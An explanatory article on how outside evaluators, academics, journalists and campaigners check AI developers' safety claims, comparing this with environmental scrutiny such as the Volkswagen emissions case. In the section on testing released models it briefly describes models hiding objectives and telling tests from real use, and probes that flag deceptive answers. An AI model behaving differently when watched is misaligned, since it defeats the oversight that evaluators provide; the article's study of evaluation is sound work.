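# Outside scrutiny of AI safety claims: the capacity and independence of evaluators, researchers and journalists

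## What an outside check of a safety claim requires

In outside scrutiny of AI safety claims, people not employed by an AI company check what it publishes about the safety of its models. This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

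A safety claim is a developer's public statement about what its model can or will do, how well its safeguards work, or how the company manages risk. Developers make many of these claims in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, states that the company's model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. The company measured this with its own test suite, and it trained Beam with a scoring rule much like the one in the test. Reflection AI disclosed both facts, and neither makes the number wrong, but the figure doesn't show how Beam would do on requests that somebody else chose.

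Companies also have reasons to report selectively. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Selective disclosure can mislead readers without any false statement, as when a developer runs ten tests and reports only the seven that went well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, point to a precedent in the energy industry, where companies did not fully share what they knew about climate impacts with policymakers or the public.

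Developers can also have a good reason to withhold information. They already leave out some details of how a person might misuse a model to build chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help someone do it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left something out for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Self-testing is nonetheless the norm. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The law mostly accepts this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either).

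### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, the developer's own staff test the model. In second-party testing, the developer hires a contractor to do it. In third-party testing, outsiders do it, and Bommasani and colleagues see its distinctive value in the testers' lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer. They add that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company could hire, and that a more varied group will notice a wider range of problems.

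Developers use the term more loosely. The "third party" assessors described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish. OpenAI offers them payment, which some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. But by the California report's standard, an assessor who accepts those terms is close to a contractor. The wider usage is now common, so "third-party evaluator" here means any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence. A particular evaluator's independence cannot be judged without seeing the terms of its agreement with the developer.

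Outside checks also vary in purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, writes that third-party assessments may help "to confirm or build confidence in safety claims", but a useful check must also be able to find a claim false.

The outsiders are a mixed group:

- Specialist evaluators test models as their main business. METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio writes tests of biological knowledge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs and VirtueAI.
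- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Ten members, from Kenya to the European Union, belong to the network behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators.
- Academics build tests, run them mostly on models already on sale, and publish the methods. Some of this work can breach a developer's terms of service, hence the calls for a safe harbor that would protect good-faith researchers.
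- Journalists work from documents, interviews and their own trials of a product.
- Campaign groups gather evidence of harm and press companies, regulators and courts to respond. On pollution, unlike AI, they can often take the measurements themselves.

### Four steps

Any outside check requires four steps. The outsider obtains evidence, analyses it and publishes the result, and then somebody with the power to act on that result has to receive it. *Audit Cards* (2025) divides an evaluation into designing the test, running it and publishing the findings. That fairly describes an evaluator's job, but it omits the final step, which is needed for the check to change anything. Bommasani and colleagues, who argue for more openness, concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress.

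If any step fails, the work done in the earlier steps is wasted. An evaluator who finds a fault but may not publish it can only advise the developer privately. If the finding is public but nobody can delay the model, fix it or penalise the company, the check only documents the fault.

### Capacity and independence

How far an outsider can get in checking a safety claim depends on their capacity and independence. Capacity is the staff, skill, time, computing power and money needed to carry out a check and repeat it. Independence is the freedom to choose what to test, judge the result and publish it without undue influence from the developer or a funder.

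Capacity and independence can each exist without the other. Suppose a testing firm has capacity but little independence. It has forty engineers and a large computing budget, but its contract lets the developer pick the topics and approve the final text. The engineers spend six weeks testing an unreleased model and find that the model's safeguards fail in Portuguese, and the developer deletes that paragraph from the report.

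Outside evaluators can be independent but lack the capacity to check a safety claim. Two retired virologists with a website and an ordinary subscription to a model, for example, would owe nothing to anyone and could publish whatever they liked. But if they asked the model fifty questions and it declined every one, they could not tell whether a determined attacker would have succeeded on the five-hundredth attempt. When the developer updated the model the next month, they would not have time to start again.

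*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about real evaluators, saying that the freedom to judge and publish and the ability to run tests "are not interchangeable". It then counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Keeping the two separate seems more useful because the remedies differ. Money and computers would help the virologists, while the testing firm needs a better contract. The two still affect each other, however. An evaluator who relies on a developer for free use of its models gains capacity but may lose some independence.

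### A worked example: biological weapons

Before testing a developer's claim such as "this model does not give meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon", an outsider has to find out what the developer meant by it.

In a safety claim, "this model" could mean the product on sale, with its filters and trained refusals, or the same model with those safeguards removed. The difference is large. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because of evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Any claim that such a model is safe therefore depends on its safeguards.

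"Meaningful" is worse because it needs a baseline and a threshold. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially worsening the risk relative to comparable models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are also public. A dangerous model could get that rating if the comparable models were equally dangerous.

The easiest evidence to gather is an exam score. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test on which 33% is enough to beat the median expert, which sounds alarming next to a "Limited" rating. Reflection AI rightly cautions that the test does not establish whether a model would improve anyone's work in a laboratory, since answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry one out.

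A human uplift trial gets closer by comparing a group that works with the model to a control group that works without it. The difference in performance serves as the measure of the model's contribution (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Without being taught how, the participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

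An outsider with enough money can find the laboratory, the participants and the ethics approval, but the right versions of the models are harder to get. In this trial the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because leaving them on would have meant measuring the filters as well. With a closed model, only the developer can switch the filters off, so an outsider depends on the access the company grants. OpenAI reports giving some biology testers versions both with and without safeguards.

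Developers also hold much of the existing evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran novice trials internally for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies partly on private tests for the most dangerous biological workflows.

**Analysis.** Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. This would give a developer only weak support for the claim. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The group with AI models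 was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So a company could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the same trial that a critic truthfully describes as "ahead at 21 of 22 steps". An outsider needs the full data and a statistician to see that the two reports are about the same trial. Even then, experts have not agreed on how much help counts as meaningful, as Hong and colleagues observe.

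A tester's effort also matters when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which letting the model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who allowed only a tenth as much text would have reported a weaker model. Similarly, participants in the biology trial might have got more out of the models with better training in using them, and those models date from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

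**Publication.** The evaluator may not control whether its findings are published. Under the contract terms that OpenAI has released, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and the evaluator must submit any publication for written approval. Evaluators are least free to discuss tests done before release, when the findings could still stop a dangerous model from going out.

Biology adds a difficulty unrelated to corporate secrecy, because a full account of how a model helped could itself help an attacker. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to weigh the risks of publishing their trial and to authorise publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. They had no authority over the trial's design, and the paper was published with its awkward details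 intact, but the developers' industry body still had a seat on the board that cleared the results.

An outside check also requires someone to act on its findings. Suppose a trial found that a model doubled a novice's chance of success. The developer could postpone the release, strengthen the filters or retrain the model. If the model is closed, the developer can still strengthen the filters or retrain it after launch. Developers do sometimes act on outside findings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems, from work that included tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. This is OpenAI's own account, and the decision to act was also OpenAI's.

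An academic group that has no relationship with an AI company might struggle to report a flaw to it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which existed or which applied to their case. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher who finds a weakness common to several companies' models has to contact each company separately.

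Outsiders can download and test an open-weight model such as Beam without asking permission, which removes the worst obstacle at the evidence step. But anyone else can download it too, and people who already have copies keep them whatever the tests later show.

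## How environmental groups and journalists check company claims

Environmental groups can often check a company's claims without its cooperation, much as anyone can test an open-weight model. With the right instruments, outsiders can measure the exhaust from a car or the waste water from a factory. In the United States, private citizens can also sue many polluters when the government doesn't. Journalists seldom bring such cases, but they use the same measurements and public records.

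### The Volkswagen road tests

The best-known outside check of this kind began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions from diesel cars were feasible. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma. The ICCT commissioned tests of diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University bid for the work in November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and the ICCT awarded them about $69,387.

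The search for suitable cars moved the project from West Virginia and Florida to Southern California. The team tested three cars, renting two from agencies and getting the third from a private owner, so it didn't need any manufacturer's agreement. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) called the cars only Vehicles A, B and C. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) attributed the two worst results to Volkswagen engines. The team's later slides identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

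Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which samples exhaust on the road. The system, its gas bottles and two people together added more than 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen. The team drove five set routes, through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco and up a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. One of the Los Angeles routes closely followed the streets on which engineers had based the original federal laboratory test.

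The two Volkswagens also went through the official test, on rollers in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. The researchers ran their portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments during the Passat's tests, so that nobody could easily dismiss the road figures as faulty readings.

| Car | NOx on the five road routes, relative to the US limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
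| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not among the laboratory tests |

Road driving is harder on an engine than a laboratory cycle, but that couldn't easily account for a gap this large. The engines in the road tests were also already warm, which favoured the cars because diesels usually emit more NOx after a cold start. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), an analysis for the US Congress, inferred from the BMW's results that Volkswagen's problem did not appear to be one of technical feasibility.

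Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested and warned against generalising to a type of vehicle or technology. They found a discrepancy but not its cause, which was in software they had not examined.

The team presented its data in March 2014 and delivered the full report in May. The California board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then put increasingly specific questions to Volkswagen and tested the cars themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's employees spent more than 18 months replying with data and presentations meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. During 2014 its engineers improved the cheating software, using the steering wheel's angle to help detect a test. They installed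 the new version in existing cars through updates and told regulators that it would improve durability and emissions.

On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California Air Resources Board that the company's diesels had a "defeat device", software that recognised the standard, published driving cycles of the official test. It ran the full emissions controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where NOx reached up to 40 times the limit. By the EPA's account, the engineers admitted this only when it became clear that the regulators would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. On 18 September the EPA and the board announced violations covering about 482,000 cars. The board's joint announcement with the EPA, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credits the university and the ICCT with raising the questions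 that led to the discovery.

The EPA then tested every light-duty diesel model from 2015 and 2016, and in November it accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its larger engines as well. It also withheld the certificates that the company needed to sell its 2016 diesels. In January 2016 the California Air Resources Board rejected Volkswagen's first repair plan, explaining in *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* that the plan lacked the detail needed for a technical evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* puts the partial settlement reached that June at $14.7 billion, including $10 billion to buy back cars. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion in penalties.

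A contract worth less than $70,000 started the investigation, but the researchers could not have finished it on their own. They had no power to demand an explanation or stop a sale. They also relied on a regulator's laboratory for the test results that made their road results so striking by comparison.

### Public records and satellites

Outsiders cannot run their own tests inside a chemical plant, so they often start with figures that companies must report by law. The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release into air, water and land. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Sites in the covered industries report every year if they have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The EPA publishes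 the figures for each site and chemical.

Residents can look up a nearby factory in the Toxics Release Inventory, and reporters can use it to rank factories across the country. The economist James Hamilton studied the first release of the data and found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. Publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. In 2021 the newsroom ProPublica mapped more than a thousand hot spots of cancer-causing industrial air pollution. It used five years of EPA modelling, which draws on the inventory, and did not need interviews with the companies.

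The inventory's weakness is that companies supply the numbers. They may estimate their releases, and the law doesn't require them to install new monitors to measure them. The figures are self-reported, like much of a system card, but the government chooses the chemicals and the reporting rules. A site that meets the criteria cannot publish its ammonia figure and leave out a benzene figure that looks bad, and the EPA can penalise it if it does.

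Satellites reduce the dependence on self-reports, at least for methane, a strong greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. A satellite measures sunlight reflected from the ground, and scientists calculate how much methane is in the air below from how much light is missing at those wavelengths. They combine that with wind speed to estimate how fast a leak is releasing gas. In 2019, Sudhanshu Pandey and colleagues used the European satellite instrument TROPOMI to estimate that a blown-out gas well in Ohio, operated by a subsidiary of ExxonMobil, had released about 120 tonnes of methane an hour in 2018.

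TROPOMI scans most of the globe every day, but each of its pixels covers several kilometres, so it may detect a plume without showing which of several neighbouring sites produced it. Other satellites capture much finer detail over smaller areas. Cloud obstructs all of them, and they can miss a leak that starts and stops between passes. The equipment is also expensive. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, had its own satellite, MethaneSAT, which cost about $88 million to build. It went into orbit in March 2024, and the operators lost contact with it 15 months later.

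### The right to sue

Regulators may not act on good measurements. Since 1972 the US Clean Water Act has let "any citizen" directly sue a polluter that breaches the limits in its discharge permit. A citizen can also sue the EPA for failing to carry out a duty the Act makes mandatory.

A citizen must give the company, the EPA and the state 60 days' notice before suing, which gives the government the chance to act first. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court, the citizen cannot start a separate case. Otherwise, the citizen can ask the court to order compliance and impose penalties for each day of violation. The penalties go to the US Treasury, but the court can order the company to pay a winning citizen's legal costs, so a small group can afford to sue a large company.

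Proof of a permit violation is often easy to get. Permit holders have to sample their own waste water and file the results, which are public. A campaigner can compare the mercury levels a company reports with the limit in its permit and count the violations without visiting the site. To dispute the count, the company has to challenge its own figures. However, citizens generally can't sue over violations that have completely stopped, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that they must allege a continuing or intermittent violation.

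They also need standing, the right to bring a particular case to court. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out the test that federal courts still use. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court ruling must be likely to remedy it.

Defenders of Wildlife had challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to consult wildlife officials about endangered species. Two of the group's members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Both said they hoped to go back, but neither had a definite plan. The Court held that a wish to return "some day" was not an imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act had a citizen-suit provision much like the Clean Water Act's, but the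 Court reasoned that Congress could not turn everybody's interest in seeing the law obeyed into a personal right to sue.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) went better for campaigners. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina that exceeded its permit's mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave 60 days' notice that they would sue, the company asked the state regulator to sue it. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the regulator's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge decided that this wasn't diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit continue.

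The judge also found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. Laidlaw argued that the groups therefore had no injury to complain of, but the Supreme Court replied that the relevant injury is to the plaintiff. Local members had testified that they avoided fishing, swimming and picnicking by the river because they feared the pollution, and the Court found this response reasonable and sufficient to show injury. It also held that penalties could remedy the injury, even though the Treasury collects them, because they discourage further violations.

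After *Laidlaw*, a campaign group needs somebody with a real connection to the affected place in order to sue, but it doesn't need to prove ecological damage. Such people are fairly easy to find for a river, because people live near it. It is much less obvious who could show a comparable injury from a misleading AI safety claim.

### Scrutiny and selective disclosure

These powers plainly worked in particular cases, but it is harder to establish whether outside pressure makes companies more candid in general. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* examines this question using data on 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) summarise their study in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*.

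One measure of selective disclosure compares the share of its relevant environmental indicators that a company publishes with the share of its environmental damage those indicators represent. For example, a hypothetical cement maker publishes eight of its ten relevant indicators, including office waste and water use, but omits the two that cover kiln emissions. It looks 80% transparent, yet the eight published figures might account for only a tenth of the harm it does. If so, a company that published only the two kiln figures would look less transparent but disclose the indicators responsible for the other nine-tenths.

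Marquis and colleagues found that more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, although they have more to hide. The researchers attribute this to closer scrutiny from regulators, campaigners and others. The effect was stronger in countries with many environmental groups or with strong civil liberties and political rights. It was also stronger for damaging companies headquartered in more globalised countries or listed on a foreign stock exchange, where managers face stricter expectations of openness.

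The pattern fits the theory that scrutiny deters selective disclosure, but a correlation across countries cannot prove it. Countries with many environmental groups probably differ from those with few in their wealth, courts, newspapers and environmental laws, any of which might make companies more forthcoming. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Disclosure could also encourage scrutiny, if groups form more easily where companies already publish usable data. Nobody assigned environmental groups to countries at random, but an experiment in Gujarat, India, did randomly change how factories' pollution auditors got their work and pay.

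The study also can't separate the effects of campaigners' different tools, such as lawsuits, measurements and bad publicity. And it covers what companies disclosed, not whether the figures were true. A carmaker that published a NOx figure from a rigged test would have counted as disclosing its NOx emissions.

### How much better off environmental groups really are

Environmental scrutiny can easily look stronger than it is. Volkswagen began designing the engine in 2006 and sold cars with the cheating software in the United States from 2008. A federal programme required manufacturers to test cars already on the road, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci notes that neither check caught the fraud. European regulators missed it too, although the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide. The outsiders who caught it were looking for something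 else, and the fraud might have run for several more years if the ICCT had chosen three BMWs to test.

Environmental groups also lack access to most of the places that matter to them. They can't enter a refinery to inspect a valve or read the maintenance log. Their best court evidence often comes from the company's own meters, so a company that falsifies its samples can prevent a citizen suit. Nobody outside Volkswagen could see the meetings at which managers approved the cheating, and investigators needed the powers of a criminal inquiry to reconstruct them later.

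Funding is a further constraint. Campaign groups depend on donors, whose interests help decide which pollutants get attention, and even a university laboratory needs someone to pay for its tests. The ICCT paid for the Volkswagen tests. Automotive Testing Technology International reported a complaint by Fiat Chrysler about a later test of its diesels by the same West Virginia laboratory. The carmaker said that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work, and that the laboratory was unwilling to discuss the report. This is one side's account, and a measurement isn't wrong because a litigant paid for it. But a laboratory that is independent of the company it tests may still be influenced by others, and readers can't tell whether it was if it won't explain its methods.

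The groups also lose in court. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to rules that exempted small logging projects in national forests from public comment. The groups had a great many members, some of whom were very likely to visit an affected forest at some point, but the Court required them to identify a specific member and a particular place. Even when groups win, the penalty can be modest. The trial judge calculated that Laidlaw had gained about $1.09 million by failing to control its mercury discharges, but fined it $405,800.

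Environmental groups therefore have a partial advantage over AI evaluators. They can often establish that a company exceeded a limit, but they are much worse at finding out why, and they usually need a regulator or a court to complete the investigation.

### What carries over to AI

An outsider can test an AI model on public sale much as they could test a rented Jetta. Volkswagen's software could recognise a published test, but the West Virginia team got round it, without knowing it was there, by driving the way people normally drive. Testers can likewise open an ordinary account and use a model as customers would, instead of repeating the benchmark on which the developer reported its score. They can then compare the results on tasks they chose themselves with the system card.

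Even this case is only partly comparable to testing an AI model. The Jetta didn't change during the tests and Volkswagen didn't know who was driving it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter it between tests and link the requests to an account.

A pollution reading can also be compared with a legal limit. "Thirty-five times the standard" is clear because the standard was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. Experts have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a model gives "meaningful help" to a bioweapon maker. Selective disclosure by AI developers is also hard to measure. Marquis and colleagues could compare what companies revealed with an estimate of the damage those companies did, but a reader of a system card usually has no independent list of the tests the developer ran or of the risks that mattered most.

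Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model the way they can measure a car's exhaust on a public road or detect pollution by satellite. Staff may use the model inside the company for months before anyone else can. A subscription also does not let outsiders check a developer's claims about its internal procedures, such as that its safety team can block a launch or that it monitors the AI agents its engineers use. Checking these claims takes documents, interviews or access to the systems themselves, and the developer controls most of that unless an employee leaks information or a public authority compels disclosure.

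## What outsiders can establish without a developer's permission

Anyone with an account can question a released AI model, and anyone can read what its developer publishes. Journalists can also draw on employees' accounts and leaked documents. None of this requires an agreement with the developer, although the company may close the account of someone whose tests break its terms of service.

### Testing released models

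To test a closed model, an outsider writes or borrows a set of tasks, sends them to the model and scores the answers. This is called black-box access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester's choice of tasks and scoring method can change the result.

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The earlier o1 had the same score, so o3 appeared to be no better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains why it probably was better. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored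 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so the first result could mislead readers even if no one intended it to.

Tests like this are much better at showing that a model *can* do something than at ruling things out. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that a model's behaviour is enough to establish that it has a capability, or to put bounds on its bias. But they argue that no amount of behaviour can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use, so the problem isn't purely theoretical.

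Outside groups also run standard safety tests on many companies' models and publish the scores side by side. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, draws on four such sources. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, warns that these scores miss much of the harm people report from AI products, including self-harm and psychosis.

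Outsiders can establish far more about open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, or retrain it to remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them. They also have white-box access, meaning they can study the model's internal workings. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for closed models. They may do worse on kinds of deception that nobody has thought to include in the data.

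Outsiders can't learn from a model's weights alone where its behaviour came from. Developers often build one open model on another, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this leaves users unable to tell whether a model inherited its refusals. The documentation often doesn't help, because many developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they tested it or what failures they saw.

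### Reading the test reports

The easiest check is to read a system card closely and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Reed and colleagues did this with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. It lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, such as the exact model version, the number of questions and the scores of human experts. They applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the team then invited each company to object.

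Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one company, but no company came close to meeting that many on any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. None of the three published an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or a statement of which results would have changed its conclusion.

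The omissions can matter a good deal. Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and Gemini turned out to beat them on three of six tests and possibly match them on the rest. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version, which flatters the model.)

STREAM measures reporting, so a company could score well by fully documenting a poor test. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

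Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the websites AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, went further in 2025, arguing that the companies' reports mostly fail to support their claims that the models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but didn't explain why it concluded that o3 couldn't yet give novices that help. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model at hacking three simulated networks. The earlier model had already passed two of them, and Anthropic gave no scores for Opus 4.

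Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests failed to bring out their models' full abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that had already scored 0.51 in tests by the evaluator METR. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the gap.

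Some readers disagreed with him. One defended Anthropic's very high thresholds for danger by arguing that the tests left out much of what makes real projects hard, such as remembering a large body of work, so a high score meant less than it seemed to. That was a reasonable defence in 2025, though Anthropic hadn't made it itself. It is much weaker now, because by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Another reader asked a fair question about who decides what counts as a good evaluation. STREAM answers only the part of it that concerns reporting.

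A gap in the published argument doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Stein-Perlman allowed that the companies might have better reasons than the ones they published, but he complained that readers can't tell whether they do. Reed and colleagues support his central point, since they also found no company that stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

This kind of reading gets harder when a developer stops claiming that a model lacks dangerous abilities and instead claims that its safeguards are strong enough. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a later critique, OpenAI stated that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but published nothing substantive about its security. Google DeepMind stated that it had reached the level its own policy recommends, but also gave no justification. The critic found this claim entirely credible,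 but on general grounds, because there was no evidence to assess.

### Scoring and comparing safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

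Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision from any competitor on each criterion would have scored 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. The scores also cover companies' promises rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which raises a question about their independence.

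The Future of Life Institute's grades are newer, from July 2026. Its reviewers used SaferAI's set of indicators but made their own judgements.

| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, July 2026, Future of Life Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The scales differ, so the table can't show whether any company improved. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Its method also produced some odd grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, yet each got a D-, just below xAI. They received those grades largely because of the Chinese government rules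 they are subject to.

Comparing successive versions of a framework takes less judgement than grading a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced each commitment from one version to the next. Where a developer had published an account of its revisions, Zhu checked whether the account disclosed each important change and its direction. For 252 of 392 changes (64%), it did not. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the commitment or its general type counts as disclosure.

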